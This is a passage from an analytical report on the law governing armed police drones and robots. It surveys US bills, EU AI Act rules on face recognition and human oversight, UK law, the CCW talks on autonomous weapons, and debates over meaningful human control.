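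The National Police Association, an advocacy group, stated in The Droning Company's *National Police Association Endorses the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026) that drones under the bill would contain "only nonlethal devices like cameras and sensors". The bill's text contradicts this, because its definition covers a drone only if it carries at least one weapon. The association also says that federal law generally keeps police drones out of the airspace. But more than 1,000 emergency agencies have waivers for their first-responder programmes, so police do not need this bill to send a camera into a siege.

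The best argument for the House version is that it covers few situations. It applies only to active shooter events, in which someone is killing or trying to kill people with a gun or explosives and would continue unless immediately stopped by force. Police could normally shoot such a person under *Garner*, so a working Taser would be the milder choice. The bill also requires the FAA to review the weapons and assess how well the drones perform indoors.

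Some of its details are less reassuring:

- The FAA must begin writing rules for approving such drones within 60 days of reporting on the pilot programme, even if the results are poor.
- Police must operate the drones, but the text does not say that a person must decide on each use of force. It allows "targeting sensors" without saying what they may do.
- It leaves the general ban on dangerous weapons in place while creating a route to approval for weapons that may fall under it.

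Requiring police to operate the drones would also exclude private pilots like those in the school trials. Manufacturers could fly the drones only for testing and demonstrations.

A Senate version appears to be broader. According to the Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026), it would cover situations that pose a significant risk to human life, for example a hostage event, and would allow weapons "such as a taser". It would also streamline FAA approval for SWAT teams. Justice argues that drones would protect officers without requiring them to use deadly force. He may be right about some sieges, but a man holding a knife to a hostage could still react if the Taser missed.

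The House bill has not advanced since it went to the aviation subcommittee in May 2025, according to LegiList's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### State and city bills in 2026

Massachusetts has come closest to a general ban. The state House of Representatives' bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to build, sell, own or operate an armed robot or drone, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offence. Its definition of a weapon includes irritants and rubber bullets. The bill would also ban anyone, including the police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person, even if the robot is unarmed. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, but it then still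 needed the Senate's approval.

Under the bill, police could use armed robots for bomb disposal and related training. Otherwise, they could use one only to destroy property, and only when there was an imminent threat of death or serious injury. For example, they could blow open a door to reach a hostage. The newspaper described the exception more broadly, reporting that police could still use armed robots against "imminent threats".

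Even under this wording, a department that set off a bomb near a gunman, as Dallas police did, might claim that it meant only to destroy the wall. The Massachusetts House of Representatives could rule out that claim by adding that police may not use the exception to injure anyone. The bill does give people a right to sue, and it requires police to list every use of an armed robot, including its target and purpose, in a quarterly public record.

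New York City council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced the Asimov Act on 30 April 2026, according to SamSearch's *New York City Council Advances Legislation to Ban Armed Police Robots* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reported that the bill would ban the police from arming robots or using them in ways likely to cause physical injury. An earlier bill, which Human Rights Watch (2021) recommended to other cities, set a higher threshold for unarmed robots, forbidding only uses substantially likely to cause death or serious injury.

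A New York State bill goes further and would also ban police from using robots for surveillance. It has been in a Senate committee since January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049*. By contrast, the state's proposed Responsible Robotics Act would exempt the police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

In October 2026, council member Liliana Bakhtiari's Human Authority over Lethal Technology (H.A.L.T.) Act came before Atlanta's leaders. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) attributes the proposal to her concern about AI in policing and the military.

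The table compares the main state and city rules, including those that are still proposals.

| Place | Machines covered | Lethal weapons | Less-lethal weapons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Police drones | Banned | Allowed | Law since 2015 |
| Virginia | Public bodies' drones | Banned | Banned if they make the drone "weaponised" | Law |
| Illinois | Police drones | Banned | Banned | Law since 2023 |
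| California | Drones and ground robots | Local approval | Local approval | Law since 2022 |
| San Francisco | Robots | Banned | Not covered by the ban | City policy since December 2022 |
| Massachusetts | Drones and ground robots | Banned against people | Banned against people | Passed the House in 2026 |
| New York City | Police robots | Banned | Banned | Introduced in April 2026 |
| New York State (S 3049) | Police robots | Banned | Banned | In committee |

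Much new drone legislation is about surveillance. Ohio's 2026 law, for example, requires a warrant for a drone search wherever officers would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). The Policing Project's model policy, *Police Robots*, treats drones and ground robots together and argues that regulation should preserve their safety benefits while limiting the harm to civil rights. Legislators who are already writing warrant rules for drones could decide in the same bill whether police may arm them.

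## What does European law require of AI used in policing and border control?

The European Union regulates the software that police use to find people, but it has almost no rules on the weapons that such software might control. The main law on this software is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act restricts live face recognition in public places, and from December 2027 it will impose safety duties on many police and border systems. None of its articles mentions armed robots or drones. An older EU directive on police data probably does more than the Act to stop a machine from firing on its own.

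### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses it. Policing has no such exemption. If an army lends the police a drone with targeting software, the Act covers police use of it.

*Recital 24* in the AI Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that public international law is a better framework for armies' use of AI in lethal force. Lawmakers gave no similar explanation for police weapons.

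A government might try to avoid the AI Act's duties by describing ordinary policing as national security. The legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow this loophole somewhat. Under the guidelines, a supplier that intends a high-risk system for both police and intelligence services must meet the Act's duties, although the intelligence services remain exempt. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

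### Live face recognition in public

Article 5(1)(h) generally forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. This means identifying people as events happen, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Act allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
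- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, national law must permit the search, and a judge or independent authority must authorise it. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. Article 5(3) also forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

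The ban does not apply at border crossing points, including passport control, because the European Commission does not consider them publicly accessible. It normally does apply in the street leading to the crossing.

### High-risk systems and the delay to 2027

Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses, which are legal if makers and users meet certain conditions. Point 1 covers remote biometric identification. Point 6 covers five police uses, including lie detectors and software that profiles suspects. Point 7 covers migration and border control, including systems that detect people. The main duties are:

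| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 9 | Makers must manage risks throughout the system's life |
| 12 | The system must keep automatic logs, including who verified a remote biometric match |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |
| 15 | The system must be accurate, robust and secure |
| 26 | Users must assign competent overseers and normally keep logs for at least six months |
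| 27 | Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |

The European Commission counts surveillance towers and drones as high-risk if they flag people so that border guards can respond. American-style border towers would therefore have to meet the duties for high-risk systems in Europe. Number plate readers and gun detectors are generally not on the high-risk list, so the errors that led police to point guns at Denise Green and the boys at Kenwood High School mostly involved technology that these duties don't cover.

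A gun detector could still be on the list under one point, 5(d), which covers software that dispatches the police or other emergency services. It would probably qualify if its maker intended it to decide when or where to send officers, but not if it only alerted a person who made that decision.

Almost none of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The main dates are now:

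- **2 February 2025:** the restrictions on live face recognition took effect, and the 2026 law did not delay them.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties begin for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** the duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, a year later than planned.
- **2 August 2030:** older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

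The August 2030 deadline gives police and border agencies a reason to buy early. If a supplier has sold even one unit of a model before December 2027, it may keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. An agency could buy the model in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) contains the Act's most specific rule on human control. Nobody may act on a remote biometric match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

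Article 14(5) allows an exception to the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to use force after a match. A police chief cannot waive the check alone, because the exception needs a basis in law. But Article 14(5) does not define "disproportionate" or require a substitute for the check, so a legislature could let a single officer confirm a match.

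Even where the rule requiring a two-person check applies, it may not demand much. The operator can be one of the two people, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If each person wrongly approves one false match in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when they judge independently, but one in ten does when the second person always agrees with the first. A sensible system would hide the first person's answer until the second had decided.

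The rule also applies only to remote identification. The European Commission says that comparing a custody photo with a database is not remote, because the suspect takes part. The rule might therefore not require a second person to confirm the result when officers photograph someone they have already detained, as they did with a woman in the Oregon immigration raid.

More importantly, the two people confirm who someone is, not whether force is necessary. They could correctly identify a murder suspect who was standing still with his hands up, when force would be unnecessary.

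The rest of Article 14 still applies if a law removes the two-person check. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

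### Two armed drones

Suppose a police force wants two drones that fire without human approval. One searches a street for a wanted man's face and fires an electric-shock device when it finds him. The other fires at anyone holding a gun-shaped object.

#### The drone that recognises a face

Using this drone over a public street is already illegal unless one of the three exceptions applies. A murder suspect might qualify, with a judge's authorisation, but a shoplifter would not. Even against a murder suspect, the automatic shot would probably break Article 5(3), because it would be based on the match alone. If the police use the shock to arrest the suspect, they take away his liberty, so a government lawyer would have a weak case for arguing that the shock has only a physical effect and not a legal one.

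From December 2027, the high-risk duties would also apply. Two people would have to confirm the match before the drone fired, unless a law had waived the check. Someone would also have to be able to stop the drone, though that ability would be of little use if the drone fired a fraction of a second after finding a face. The maker could not avoid these duties by presenting the face recognition and the weapon control as separate programs, because the European Commission treats AI components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

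#### The drone that looks for guns

The other drone does not need to identify anyone, so neither the restrictions on face recognition nor Article 14(5) applies to it.

Point 6 probably does not apply either. The European Commission's list of police systems that are generally not high-risk includes software that detects weapons, and even software that detects "a physical position that could indicate someone is holding a weapon". The Commission reaches a similar conclusion on its website about a drone that looks for armed people at a crime scene.

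The Commission was presumably thinking of software that informs an officer. It says the high-risk entries mainly concern AI that police apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. A drone that shoots people plainly fits both descriptions, but Annex III is an exhaustive list, so a court could not add the drone merely because it is dangerous. The Commission can propose new entries through a delegated act under Article 7, and armed police systems would be an obvious candidate.

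Point 7(d) covers border-control systems that detect people, even without identifying them. A gun-detecting drone would therefore probably be high-risk if it guarded a border fence, but not if it was used in a city square.

### Automated decisions by police

The Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law on how police handle personal data, probably covers both drones. Its Article 11 requires member states to forbid decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. An electric shock or a bullet clearly affects someone significantly. The AI Act leaves this directive intact, so police cannot wait until 2027 to comply.

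Article 11 covers the gun-detecting drone if its video counts as personal data, which it normally does when someone could identify the people in it. It is less clear whether the article would cover a border gun that reacted only to a blurred heat shape. Ordinary immigration work usually falls under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which has a similar rule.

Article 11 also has an exception that lets EU or national law authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Nobody can undo a shock, so the human would have to intervene before the drone fired, and the decision would then no longer be fully automated. This argument relies on the purpose of the rule, which the EU's Court of Justice has not applied to a weapon.

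A police force might try to avoid Article 11 by having an operator press a button to approve each shot. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. If judges applied the same reasoning to police, having an operator who approved every alert would not be enough to avoid Article 11.

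The table shows how the main rules apply to the two drones.

| Rule | Drone that recognises a face | Drone that looks for guns |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on live face recognition | Banned in public, with three exceptions | Do not apply |
| High-risk duties from December 2027 | Apply | Probably apply only in border control |
| Confirmation by two people | Required unless a law waives it | Not required |
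| Article 11 on automated decisions | Forbids automatic firing unless a law authorises it | The same, if the video is personal data |
| AI Act limits on the weapon itself | None | None |

### Who regulates the weapon?

EU safety rules do little to fill the gap in the last row. The EU's machinery regulation excludes weapons, and its aviation safety law generally exempts police and border flights. National police law therefore determines whether officers may mount a shock device on a drone, within the limits the European Court of Human Rights has set on force.

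The EU does regulate trade in some of these weapons. Regulation 2019/125 (the Anti-Torture Regulation) bans exports of goods that have no practical use except execution or torture. Exporters need a permit for many other goods that police could misuse, such as shock weapons and pepper spray. Authorities must refuse the permit if they have reasonable grounds to believe that foreign police or prison staff might use the goods for torture or other ill-treatment.

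The original 2019 list covers portable shock weapons that hit one person at a time, and fixed or mountable ones that can hit several. A single-target device built into a drone fits neither category neatly. The regulation does not limit how police in the EU may use shock weapons they already own.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that month, but it binds only those that ratify it. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, with suitable oversight, remedies and risk assessments. Article 16 also requires them to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, a process where campaigners can raise the issue of armed police robots.

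The convention excludes national defence. Under Article 3(2), governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention covers ordinary policing, but it has no specific rule on weapons and no equivalent of the two-person check, so a government could ratify it without changing which weapons its police drones may carry.

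### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not bind British police. When the government began consulting on a new legal framework in December 2025, England and Wales had no statute specifically on live face recognition. Police relied on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and guidance. These laws still place some limits on police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face the South Wales Police had probably scanned. The judges objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias.

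Britain has moved away from the EU on automated decisions. Its Data Protection Act 2018 followed Article 11, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more such decisions if people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The 2025 Act keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. The face-recognition drone would therefore be subject to stricter rules than the gun-detecting one, as it is under the AI Act.

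The Home Secretary must approve any new type of less-lethal weapon for police in England and Wales, after a technical and medical assessment. A police force that wanted to put a Taser on a drone would probably have to go through this process, whatever software the drone used.

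## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover policing?

A treaty negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would probably not cover policing, because the CCW applies only to armed conflict. In November 2026 its 128 member states agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. The UN General Assembly could start talks on a broader treaty that covers policing, but its resolutions of 2023 to 2025 did not do so.

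### Why the CCW stops at armed conflict

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover each type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. The convention originally covered mainly wars between states. In 2001 its members amended Article 1 to add civil wars, but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The amended article also protects a government's responsibility "to maintain or re-establish law and order", a phrase that fairly describes police work.

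The CCW therefore does not cover the tear-gas drones at Shambhu or the pepper-gel drones in Florida. It would cover an autonomous version of the gun mount in Hebron, because the convention also applies to military occupation. In Haiti, whether a CCW protocol applied would depend on whether an armed conflict exists, which is disputed.

The exclusion has a possible exception. Article 1(7) allows protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 to change their own scope, so members could arguably write one that covers the police. But they would all have to agree, and their work so far suggests they would not.

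### Human rights in the draft text

Since 2024 a group of government experts has been drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), does not mention human rights law by name. It refers throughout to the law of war, and in a few places to international law in general, which includes human rights law. The draft puts square brackets around wording still in dispute, including a phrase limiting the definition of these weapons to the scope of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

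Apart from that phrase, the definition would fit a police weapon quite well. A system counts if it can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if it only injures people. An autonomous drone armed with pepper gel could therefore meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

The experts later revised the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of their last day of talks, the chair explained that the new definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A system still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it picks from that category itself. It apparently does not count if people have chosen the specific target or group of targets. On this reading, a drone sent to spray anyone holding a gun is autonomous, but one sent after a man an officer has selected may not be.

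The group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it a week later and said it required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft had referred more broadly to "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). The newer phrase does not exclude human rights law, which also applies in wartime, but it would not protect someone facing a police robot in a country at peace.

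Governments also disagreed about what they had adopted. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not lead to a binding treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the text to ban autonomous weapons that target people, meaning any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warned that such weapons, once developed, might spread to law enforcement, where their use would likely be incompatible with human rights law.

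The ICRC's ban would cover development as well as use, so it could help people whom the CCW does not otherwise protect. Police often buy equipment that companies first designed for armies. If no company could develop a person-hunting drone for soldiers, the police would have less to adapt. A company might still argue that it was building the drone only for the police, and that a treaty on armed conflict did not apply.

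### The conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and more than 70 supported this a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

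Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Supporters wanted to finish negotiating it by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiations, so some may have been less committed than the headline suggests.

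Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and opposed formal negotiations all week, arguing that the existing law of war was enough. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

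The CCW decides by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank during the final days:

1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
2. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. Later versions called for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
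4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both had gone.

The final wording was "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Members must also agree on that choice by consensus, which gives every opponent another veto. A binding protocol would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it, and only for the states that did, so it could hardly bind anyone before 2029.

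The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold calls the result a failure. The ministry has a point, because the previous mandate covered only "a set of elements of an instrument" and the new one covers the instrument itself.

The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Unlike the experts in Geneva, however, that committee had a mandate that named a convention from the start, and it could vote if consensus failed.

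Stanciuc reports that the instrument will be drafted under international humanitarian law. For policing, this matters more than the unresolved question of its legal force, because even a binding treaty might not cover police drones.

### The General Assembly route

The General Assembly includes every UN member, decides by vote, and can deal with any area of international law. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference in 2013, the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote a few days later.

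The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Resolution 79/62 followed a year later, by 166 votes to 3, and led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Both resolutions affirm that human rights law applies to these weapons, but the Geneva draft of December 2025 does not do so expressly. A government could therefore raise police robots in New York without first having to show that they were relevant.

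However, neither resolution set rules for policing or made it a separate subject, and the consultations were for exchanging views, not drafting. According to Stop Killer Robots, the 2025 resolution encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not order more consultations.

The Assembly has a separate process on military AI, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 under resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was prepared for them. As its title suggests, the exchanges were about armed forces, so police use of an alert system or an armed drone falls outside them unless soldiers are involved.

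Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem will now have to leave the CCW. Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive". Russia could not stop the General Assembly from starting negotiations, but it could refuse to join any resulting treaty.

### The treaty Human Rights Watch wants

In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would apply in all circumstances, including peacetime policing. The treaty would cover every autonomous weapon, so that governments would have to assess each one, but it would ban only some.

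The first obligation is a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch attaches this duty to conduct rather than to a type of machine, so that a gap in the definition would not exempt a new technology. It chose the phrase "use of force" because both soldiers and police use force.

This general duty could also cover weapons that are not fully autonomous. Suppose a drone's software marks people in a crowd as violent and an operator presses a button to spray each one, taking half a second per person. The maker could say that the drone is remote-controlled, but the duty would still apply because the operator has no time to judge whether force is needed.

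The treaty would also ban systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people. The second ban matters more for policing because it does not depend on how well the machine works. A police force could not escape it by proving that its drone recognised knives more accurately than officers did. Human Rights Watch argues for this ban because target profiles reduce people to data such as weight, heat or sound, which it calls "digital dehumanization".

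Systems that target only objects would remain legal, but a third set of rules would limit, for example, where and for how long they operate. An airport could still use an automatic device to bring down an intruding drone if its staff kept proper control of the device. Remote-controlled weapons, including the pepper-gel drones in American schools, would also remain legal as long as the pilot really decided on each use. The proposal is much narrower than the ban on all bodily harm by police robots that the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants in the United States.

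Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty, which is more than belong to the CCW. Because the count measures support for some kind of treaty, it does not show that all 129 want one that covers their own police.

### The case for leaving the police out

Supporters of a narrower treaty can argue that the CCW is poorly suited to regulating police. It brings together military lawyers, weapons experts and most leading military powers, including the United States, Russia and China. Britain praised it in September for "grounding these discussions in international humanitarian law". Few of the delegates know much about policing a protest. Including policing would also give governments that already dislike the treaty another reason to block it, and might delay protection for civilians in current wars.

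The rules for war and policing can also reasonably differ. International law has long banned expanding bullets in war, but many police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone behind him. A treaty that set the same rules for every setting might therefore be unsuitable for one of them.

Extending a treaty on autonomous weapons to policing could weaken the protection people have now. General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life, already covers autonomous weapons in peacetime. The December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which might allow a commander to approve a category of targets in advance. If negotiators extended that phrase to policing unchanged, a police chief could cite it to defend a drone that human rights law probably forbids.

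Governments tend to regard policing as their own business, and the CCW's paragraph on law and order reflects this. In September, Russia wanted each state to choose how it keeps humans in control of its weapons. That position concerned the law of war, but a government that holds it is unlikely to welcome outside rules for its police.

This last argument is the weakest, because states have accepted international limits on police weapons before. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided, with Russia voting against, that using such drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement.

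The practical arguments are better, but they support making a narrow treaty first, not ignoring the police. Negotiators in Geneva could add a sentence stating that nothing in the treaty weakens human rights law or implies approval of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. That would require very little of the military powers, and it would stop a police force from arguing that it may use these weapons because the treaty doesn't mention policing.

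### Three models for a police drone

Earlier weapons treaties have dealt with policing in three ways. The CCW leaves it out, the Mine Ban Treaty includes it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an exception for it.

Many governments were dissatisfied with the CCW, which had restricted landmines in 1996 without banning them all, so they negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outside the UN. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The promise applies to border police as well as armies, so the treaty would probably forbid the explosive charges that East Germany fixed to its border fence.

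The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons uses nearly the same words. A charge that a soldier sets off by remote control is not an anti-personnel mine, because someone decides when it explodes. The same distinction separates a drone that picks its own victims from one with a pilot. A treaty built on this model would not cover the bomb that Dallas police set off remotely in 2016.

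The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also applies at all times, but it allows police to use tear gas and pepper spray, which armies may not use as a method of warfare. One reason for the difference is that soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is deadly, and may retaliate with something worse. The types and quantities of chemicals must still be consistent with law enforcement, and human rights law governs each use. But the convention does not require a person to decide when to release the gas, so it would not by itself stop the police from leaving that decision to software.

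The Chemical Weapons Convention is more permissive towards police than towards soldiers. A treaty on autonomous weapons should not copy this exception, because human rights law, which governs policing, is stricter about these weapons than the law of war is. If the treaty treats policing and war differently, it should be stricter on the police.

The table shows how each model would apply to a drone that sprays pepper gel during a protest in a country at peace, if a new treaty on autonomous weapons followed that model.

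| Model | Where the treaty applies | Drone that selects people itself | Drone whose pilot decides on each spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Armed conflict and occupation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Everywhere, with an exception for policing | Allowed for police | Not covered |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Everywhere | Banned, and police may not own one | Not covered |
| Human Rights Watch proposal | Everywhere | Banned | Allowed with meaningful human control |

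A use marked "not covered" could still be unlawful, because human rights law would apply. In the first row, that law would be the only international limit on the drone.

Broad treaties tend to have fewer members among the military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. But missing members are much less of a problem for a treaty on policing. A country that gives up a weapon may be at a disadvantage against an enemy that keeps it, whereas Austria's police would be no less safe if Russia's police had autonomous drones. A treaty on police weapons could therefore be worth having even if only willing states joined.

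## What would meaningful human control require of a police weapon?

Meaningful control of a police weapon requires an operator who can see the particular person it would hit, judge whether force is necessary at that moment, and refuse to use the weapon. Military definitions are usually less strict, because they let a commander make one decision for a whole attack. Having a person in charge guarantees little by itself, because in experiments people often follow bad advice from software, especially when they are hurried or unsure.

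### What the phrase has meant

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, and began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a minister told Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step" that could be "entirely legal". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that somebody always sets a weapon's mission, so the minister's promise could mean very little. The group wanted meaningful control over each attack. An operator would need enough information about the target and its surroundings, and would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those responsible would have to answer for the result.

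A later paper, Article 36 (2016), explained that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding why, does not have control in any real sense. It listed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users;
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place;
- human judgement and action at the right time, with a chance to intervene later;
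- a system of accountability.

The paper also explained that limits on area and time matter because the longer a weapon runs and the more ground it covers, the less its user can know about what it will meet. Article 36 feared that armies would define "attack" so broadly that one approval would cover many separate strikes.

Others used the phrase more loosely. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so the phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) took it to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, written by legal scholars, concentrated on how good the human involvement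 must be and which powers only a human may hold.

Governments in Geneva have instead debated "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase's meaning was still in dispute in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking governments to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a company could argue that its software supplies the judgment.

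*Stepping back from the brink* (2021) attributes the slow progress partly to the need for new diplomatic language and partly to the military value of autonomy. Article 36 accepts the common criticism that "meaningful" is vague, but argues that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments agreed on the details.

In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch sorted the requirements for meaningful human control into three groups. The decision-making requirements include an operator who understands how the system works. The technological requirements include reliability and a way for the operator to intervene. The operational requirements limit where and for how long the system runs, and what it may target.

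Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) asks for "functional understanding" of a weapon, which an operator can have without reading its code. The operator of a pepper-gel drone, for example, would need to know what makes the software mark someone as a threat, how often it is wrong, and how far the gel spreads.

### The Red Cross and Amnesty International

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the law of war as requiring human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always direct control over the weapon itself. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* would therefore allow some autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An army would have to limit the place, time and number of strikes. As far as feasible, someone would also have to supervise the weapon and be able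 to switch it off.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons if their users cannot predict what will trigger them. One of its reasons for wanting to ban autonomous weapons that target people is that a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering by the time the weapon strikes. An object's status can also change before a strike. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service.

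Amnesty International wants similar bans. It explains that banning autonomous weapons that target people would leave the police with practically no autonomous weapons, because police weapons are almost always for use on people. An army could still have an autonomous system that shoots at missiles.

Amnesty International also argues that a machine following a fixed program cannot keep reassessing a situation, as an officer must, while a machine that adapts to small changes in someone's behaviour becomes unpredictable and therefore beyond meaningful control. The second claim is weaker, because police officers adapt too, and nobody can predict exactly what they will do. But it does show why better software would not simply remove the problem, since the more freely a machine responds to events, the less its operator can claim to have decided the result in advance.

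### Why approving a category or an area is not enough

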